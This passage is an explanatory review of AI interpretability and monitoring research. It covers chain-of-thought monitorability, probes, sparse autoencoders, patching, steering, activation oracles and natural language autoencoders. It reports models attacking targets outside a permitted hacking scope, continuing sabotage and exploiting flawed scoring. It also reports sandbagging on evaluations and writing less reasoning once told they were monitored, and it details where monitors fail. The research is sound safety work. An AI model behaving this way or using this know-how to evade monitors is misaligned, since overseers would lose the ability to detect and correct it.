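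Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a particular concept and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and added the list to its activations on only some trials. On each trial, Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. When the list represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It said this before writing anything about the subject, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own earlier words.

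At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but by the rule of three, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 87% of its reports of an injection would be correct if half of all trials contained one, but only about 6% would be correct if one trial in 100 did. Its denials would be weak evidence if half of all trials contained an injection, because about 45% of them would be wrong.

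In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a painting, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. This is some evidence of introspection, because the model's judgement of what it had intended depended partly on its earlier internal state. The invented reason was a confabulation, a fluent claim unsupported by the evidence it supposedly reports.

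These experiments are evidence against the view that everything a model writes about itself is imitation, but they do not show that a model can describe its own procedures. Naming a strong, artificially added concept is much simpler than reporting how two pathways combined to produce 95. Lindsey could tell the correct reports from the incorrect ones only by controlling what was in the activations, which a user who asks a model why it gave some advice cannot do.

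### When an unfaithful account is still useful

Someone trying to catch misconduct doesn't need a complete account of a model's reasoning. If a coding assistant writes "I'll delete the failing test so the suite passes", that sentence is useful even if the rest of its chain of thought is inaccurate. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can use what it observes to infer facts about a model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* explains that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the important factors.

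In practice, chains of thought have revealed things that actions and answers did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Astra often asked for permission first, and in some cases it went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. According to its chain of thought, it had recognised that the reply was automated. Someone who saw only its actions could have taken this for a misunderstanding. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* recounts tests in which Anthropic had models continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and when it did, its outputs were much more likely than those of earlier models to be inconsistent with its chain of thought.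 A monitor that compared the two could use the inconsistency as a warning.

A more general reason to expect chains of thought to be useful is that each run of a model has a fixed number of layers, so the model has to write out its steps if a problem is hard enough, although it might disguise them. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude models' answers depended on the written steps by cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then seeing whether the answer changed.

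We can learn little about such problems from hint experiments, because following a hint takes almost no work. The same is true of another experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained models on tasks where flawed scoring rewarded them for choosing a marked wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They could exploit it without writing out any reasoning because the marked answer was in the prompt.

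OpenAI tested the harder case by giving Astra an ordinary programming task and secretly asking it to solve a mathematics problem as well, hiding the numerical answer in its code. Each problem took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw everything it wrote and did, and checked for irrelevant mathematics, caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This is good evidence that monitoring works when a task requires long written reasoning, at least if the monitor is told what to look for. The test doesn't show how much misconduct requires such reasoning, and that amount changes as models improve.

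### Less reasoning in writing

OpenAI's standard tests of monitorability give a monitor access to Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both, and ask the monitor a question with a known answer. The question might be whether a hint influenced the model, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears:

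g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should catch and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), while a monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the cases it should.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, mainly because Astra's chains are shorter, more often nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared in several tests, but not in Patient Opinion or a test of destructive actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though part of the improvement came from a task in which Astra hid confidential figures less well. Monitors that saw both the chain and the actions did worse on Astra at most chain lengths.

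OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's tests | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without writing any reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
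| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model has instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first two rows measure control. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything except the question. Sol's chain of thought included a likely candidate anyway. Astra answered correctly even though its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, so a reader of that chain would learn nothing about how Astra found the answer.

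The third row matters most for the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. The minutes are how long a problem takes a person. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. But if the figure is even roughly right, Astra can do a good deal of work in its activations alone that Sol would have had to write out, and a monitor that relies on written reasoning would miss all of it.

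The last row comes from a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The models answered multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and when OpenAI instructed them to underperform, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Choosing a wrong option needs little written reasoning, so a model should find this type of misconduct the easiest to hide. Its actions can't show whether it is sandbagging either, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one. OpenAI concluded that its monitors would probably not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

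OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The first point is a reasonable caution about the sandbagging results, but it doesn't apply to the lower scores on the standard tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. It also only partly applies to an experiment in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught every successful attack until OpenAI added a message saying that the chain of thought was being monitored. Astra then wrote much less, although it hadn't been told to evade the monitor, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

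OpenAI does not yet know why Astra has so much control over its chain of thought (CoT). This control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without writing. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the chains directly, which would have been the obvious way to teach a model to hide its reasoning. If that is right, making models more capable may also make them harder to monitor, even when developers try to prevent this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

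Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, citing section 6.6.4.10 of the model's system card. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the same underlying model is available to all users as Claude Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

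People outside the companies are in an even weaker position because they often see only a summary of the chain of thought. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Developers can read the full chains, but they are also looking for evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, and Lindsey cites the decline in monitorability as a reason to improve and deploy them.

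## Which tools read and change a model's activations, and how do they work?

A monitor that reads activations has to turn thousands of unlabelled numbers into an answer to some question, such as whether a request is dangerous. Some of the tools researchers use describe what an activation contains, some change it and measure the effect on the output, and others estimate that effect without making the change. The difference matters because an activation can contain information that has little influence on the output.

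| Tool | Question it answers | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which next word does this activation already favour? | Nothing |
| Linear probe | Does this activation indicate a particular property? | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features make up this activation? | A trained dictionary, and labels for its features |
| Activation patching | Which activations account for the difference between two outputs? | Paired prompts, and one run per activation tested |
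| Steering | What happens if a property becomes stronger or weaker? | Two contrasting sets of texts |
| Gradient attribution | What would most affect the output if it changed slightly? | One backward pass, which computes the gradients |
| Attribution graph | Through which features did the prompt lead to the output? | A trained dictionary for every layer |

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic behind these tools. The model in this example has a residual stream of three numbers instead of Llama's 4,096. The input is "The capital of France is", and the activation at the last position after a middle layer is h = (2, 1, −1).

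### Reading an activation

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). To use it, researchers multiply an activation from an earlier layer by the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only to its final activation.

Suppose h is (2, 1, −1) and the matrix has a row (1, 1, −1) for "Paris", (0, 2, −1) for "city" and (−1, 1, 1) for "Berlin". The score for a word is the dot product of its row with h, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. "Paris" gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, "city" gets 3 and "Berlin" gets −2. If these were the only words, softmax would give "Paris" a probability of 73%. The right answer already has the highest score at this layer, though later layers could still change that.

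In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these guesses usually improved gradually. After "aut", for example, an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor" and a later one as "autoregressive". But when a text was about to repeat the word "plasma", that word became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then, in a form that the lens didn't reveal.

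The lens works because the blocks only add to the residual stream, so the numbers tend to keep the same meaning from layer to layer, though not in every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a separately trained translator for each layer.

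A linear probe can test for properties that don't correspond to a next word. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and passes it through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a text is about France, and training has produced the weights w = (1, 0, −1) and the bias b = −1. The score for h is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability *p* of 0.88. To find w and b, the researcher collects activations from texts with known labels and adjusts both to reduce the average loss, which is −log *p* for texts about France and −log(1 − *p*) for the others. This text would have a loss of 0.13 if it is about France and 2.13 if it isn't, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

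Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so running the probe is the only extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that checked the prompts, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Errors fell further when a language model checked the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain.

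Long prompts caused trouble for basic probes, which average their scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long document has little effect on the result. Kramár and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the highest-scoring tokens instead.

The user of a probe must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests stayed accurate on models derived from the one they were trained on. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another, and on one set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

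Better training data can help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts labeled by whether the model's last reply contained a statement it had reason to believe was false. In most of them, an earlier part of the transcript is enough to determine the label. They also replaced the weighted sum with a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens.

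One way to monitor an agent with a probe is to insert a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe scores the step once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and the monitor uses the difference between the two scores. In simulated tasks where some agents had a hidden side task, the best probe separated sabotage from innocent steps with an AUROC of 98.7%. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and needed much more compute.

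A probe tests only for a property that somebody thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. One neuron may respond to both cats and cars, as Bereska and Gavves note, so individual neurons, though an obvious choice of part, can be hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with others. The overlaps cause little interference because any one text involves only a few of these concepts.

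A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, an encoder turns the activation into a long list *f*, with one number for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive. The example dictionary below has four features, which is more than the number of values in the activation. The threshold is 0.5, and both *b* terms are zero.

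| Feature | Encoder weights | Raw value for h | After threshold | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0, −0.4) |
| Capital cities | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Germany | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Cooking | (0, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The decoder adds twice the "France" direction to once the "capital cities" direction and gets (2, 1, −0.8), which is close to h. Training minimises the error plus a penalty for each active feature:

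L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The squared error is 0.04. With two active features and λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 and the total loss is 0.06. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which rebuild the activation less accurately.

*Gemma Scope 2* is a public collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and about a million features, of which typically 10 to 150 are active at once. Training a dictionary takes far more compute than training a probe. Google DeepMind says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but hopes the collection will still be useful to others.

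Training produces feature directions without labels, so researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, usually with a language model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model reads ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, then describes what distinguishes them. Another model can then test the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), this second model sees only the label and some new texts, and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is based on the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

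A feature's label can fit the examples that most strongly activate the feature and still be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that was active on passages of step-by-step reasoning, including one about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. It was also strongly active on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle. The feature tracked technical and geometric vocabulary, which is common in reasoning. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders avoid the labelling step by producing text directly from an activation.

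### Changing an activation

Even a correct label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Some features from an SAE responded strongly to particular names. Switching off one of these features weakened the model's preference for the right name, but with fifteen switched off, the model still preferred it on 98% of the test prompts.

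Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by replacing it with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two prompts that differ in only one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Suppose that the final logit for "Paris" is 8 higher than the one for "Berlin" on the first prompt and 8 lower on the second. The researcher:

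1. runs the model on the France prompt and saves the activation h = (2, 1, −1)
2. runs it on the Germany prompt and, at the same layer and position, replaces the activation there, say (−1, 2, 1), with h
3. lets the remaining layers continue from the new activation, and measures the gap between the two logits again

If "Paris" is now 4 ahead, the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses patching to study how models count letters, gives the general formula:

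fraction restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here that is (4 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.75. The patch might not restore the whole difference because later attention heads can still use the activations at "Germany", which the researcher did not change.

Repeating the procedure at other places shows where the relevant information is. Munigety patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and found one that restored essentially the whole gap by itself. Earlier researchers had identified the same head. All the paper's experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor.

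A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. The France and Germany prompts can show where the model represents the country, but not how it determines that the answer should be a city. To study that, the researcher could compare "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is".

The result of a patch also depends on whether it restores activations in an incorrect run or corrupts them in a correct one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another calculated the last digit, and the model needed both. If a researcher starts from a different sum and restores only one pathway, the model may still get the wrong answer, which makes that pathway look unimportant. Starting from the correct run and corrupting either pathway would show that both are necessary.

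The opposite problem arises when either of two components is enough to produce the behavior. Corrupting one has little effect because the other takes over, while restoring either one recovers the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

With steering, researchers add a chosen direction to an activation instead of replacing the whole activation. They usually find the direction by subtracting one average from another. Suppose the average activation is (2, 0, −1) for a set of texts about France and (−1, 0, 1) for similar texts about Germany. The difference is v = (3, 0, −2). Adding α times v, where α sets the strength, changes the earlier probe's score to

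w · (h + αv) + b = 2 + 5α

A negative α pushes the activation away from France.

| α | New activation | Probe score | Probability of "about France" | Top word with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.88 | Paris |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.38 | city |
| −1 | (−1, 1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | Berlin |

These changes can be calculated with arithmetic alone. The researcher still has to run the remaining layers to see whether the model's answer changes, because those layers may offset the shift.

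Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the method to character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used it to study altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collected pairs of responses to the same questions, had another model rate each response's altruism, and kept the pairs in which one response scored above the midpoint and the other below. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the less altruistic response's average from the more altruistic one's. They chose layer 20 of 28 because steering had the most stable and interpretable effects there.

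A steering vector and a probe for the same property may point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the two averages, whereas a logistic probe is fitted to separate all the training examples. In the France example, the two directions are close but different: (3, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). The direction that best separates two kinds of text may not be the best one for changing what the model writes.

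### Estimating influence without a separate run

Patching many values takes a lot of computation. Testing every neuron value that Llama 3.1 8B computes for the five-token prompt about France would take about 2.3 million runs. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the output with respect to all of these values.

Basic gradient attribution scores each input token by how much a small change to its embedding would affect a chosen output. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used this on small models they had trained to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with a given colour and horsepower. They added up the token scores in each field of the description to estimate which fields mattered to the decision.

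Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do. If *M* is the measured output, *a* is the original activation and *a′* is its replacement, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the estimate as

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Two forward passes give the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. In the patch above, the activation changed by (2, 1, −1) − (−1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, −2). If the gradient of the gap between the logits is (1, 0, −2), the estimated change in the gap is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7, while the actual change was 12, from −8 to 4.

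The estimate is wrong because it is linear, while the effect of so large a change follows a curve. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that most of the error comes from leaving out the first correction for this curvature, which researchers can calculate with a little extra work. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. This suggests using the estimate for most components and real patches for the few where it is least accurate.

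Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with more stable coefficients. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) compute these by working backwards through the model while treating some of its non-linear parts, such as the attention weights, as constants. If the coefficients in the example were (2, −1, −2), the estimate would be 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, much closer to 12.

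RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching on the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The two methods take about the same amount of computation. Attribution patching is therefore best used to find candidates for real patches, at least until someone has checked it on the model being studied.

RelP can also score input fields. In the car-buying models, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores but only about 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores, which depended much more on which field was being scored. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods track the decision, while most of the other tools they tried mainly track the task.

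These methods all score components separately, while an attribution graph also estimates how components influence one another. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced these graphs.

First, researchers train a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Its features therefore stand for steps in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

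Next, they run a prompt through a copy of the model in which transcoders replace the feed-forward blocks. The predictions are imperfect, so they add an error term at each point to make the copy match the original exactly on this prompt. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had on this prompt. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, this removes the non-linear steps between features, so the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

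influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose the France feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a later feature for saying "Paris", while the capital-cities feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. Multiplying activation by weight, the France feature contributes 3 and the capital-cities feature contributes 2. The full graph has an arrow for every pair of active features, so researchers keep only the most influential ones. *Latent Planning* kept up to 7,500 features. They then group and label what remains, and can test the graph by changing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

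Nobody knows what the error terms represent, so they leave gaps in the graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several kinds of transcoder by how much of the influence in a graph passes through their features. With the best kind, about 62% of the influence from prompt to output passed entirely through features. A more lenient score, the share of the input to each part of the graph that comes from features or prompt tokens, was about 90%. The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads focused where they did, because researchers fix the attention weights in advance. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's steps.

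Another limitation is the cost of training transcoders. Anthropic has released software for making the graphs on open-weight models, but it requires transcoders that have already been trained. *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

### Training and searching with the weights

Researchers with access to the weights can also use fine-tuning to bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show, for instance because it is sandbagging. They train it on correct answers to some questions and test it on others. If a few examples produce a large improvement on questions that require knowledge the examples don't contain, the model probably had the knowledge already. With more training, it is harder to tell whether they have revealed an ability or taught it. A model that doesn't improve may still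 have the ability, because the training may have been unsuitable.

Researchers can use gradients to search for inputs that reveal hidden behaviour. They use the gradient of an output's probability with respect to the prompt's embeddings to choose candidate replacement tokens, then test the candidates by running the model. They keep the best replacement and repeat. Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of work, finding unsafe outputs before users do, as a possible application of research on model internals.

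The search works only if each change brings the prompt measurably closer to the target, so it may find nothing if the behaviour requires an exact phrase and partial matches have no effect. It can also find a string of nonsense that forces the model to produce the output. As with a prefilled answer, this doesn't show that an ordinary prompt would have the same effect, or that anyone trained the model to produce the output.

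## Can activations be translated into plain language?

Three newer methods translate activations into words, whereas most of the tools described so far produce numbers, or features that still need labels. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, an activation oracle answers questions about an activation, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of the activation. These outputs are much easier to read than an attribution graph. But a fluent description of an activation can be wrong, just as a model's explanation of its own answer can, and a reader cannot check it by looking at the raw numbers.

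### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works only if the numbers in an earlier layer mean roughly the same thing as those in the final layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced a version that corrects for changes between layers.

The correction uses gradients. If one number in the activation at layer *l* and position *t* changed slightly, the final activations would change too, both at that position and at later ones. A table of all these effects is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers computed it for many positions in a thousand prompts and took the average:

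Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

where E stands for the average and t′ is *t* or any later position. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, this gives one table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns for each layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the table and then finish as the model itself does, with a rescaling step, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

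In the earlier example with three numbers, the activation (2, 1, −1) gave "Paris" a score of 4. Suppose an earlier layer holds the same information with the first and third numbers swapped, as (−1, 1, 2). The logit lens would give "Berlin" a score of 4 and "Paris" −2. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers back, multiplying by J also swaps them back, and "Paris" again gets 4 (leaving out the rescaling).

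The averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the prompt. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if a text mentions France. A stronger France direction then makes "yes" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would translate the direction as "yes". Few of the thousand prompts have such a rule, so the average mostly reflects the direction's general tendency to make the model say "France", now or later.

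When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens ranked "thoughts" and "consciousness" highly, along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the list changed to the word the model was about to write. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists were mostly noise.

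The basic lens covers only concepts that are a single token, though the researchers also describe extensions to longer phrases. It also produces a list of words without grammar. If "even" and "reward" both rank highly, the model might represent that even numbers earn a reward or that they forfeit one. Some of a model's work may never make it more likely to say a particular word, so the lens would miss it. When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

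### Activation oracles

Someone who wants to know whether even numbers earn a reward would rather ask a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions of this kind about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

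h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote the magnitude of a vector, so the formula gives *v* the same magnitude as *h*. The oracle can therefore accept activations of very different magnitudes without further adjustment.

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions given to a model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text can supply these examples without labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

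Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the text. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Blind guessing would almost never succeed, so the oracle must have been getting information about the secret, but most of its answers were wrong. The researchers had not trained it to express uncertainty, and it often answered even when its confidence was low.

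An obvious way to improve an oracle would be to train it on activations from the very model under investigation. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can have the opposite effect. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of these versions. For models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, the results were:

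| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact recovery of the hidden word |
|---|---|
| From the original model, which had no hidden word | 94% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| From a model hiding the same word | 35% |

These rates are much higher than 21% partly because Bersia and Gaintseva used a different model and took activations from its replies, many of which were hints. The differences between oracles were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret.

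A linear probe could still detect the hidden word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but didn't help answer the training questions. An investigator who doesn't know the word would see only a wrong answer, and might conclude that the activations contained nothing suspicious.

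### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question from the user, and most of its training needs no known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If the description is good enough for that, it should contain much of the same information as the activation.

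The training minimises the average squared error between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5, and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

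An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

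The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. A description gets a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. In early runs without a warm start, the FVE sometimes rose even as the text became garbled.

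NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Each of their NLAs also reads only one layer.

Unlike oracles, NLA verbalisers don't need a question, so the user doesn't have to suspect anything in advance and no question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. They also found it harder to recognise when the oracles made things up, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around whatever the question mentions.

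### Tests of the descriptions

If a description captures something the model uses, it should be possible to change what the model does by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

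Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might have made that word more likely without altering a plan. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. This is better evidence, because the edit named no number for the model to repeat. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

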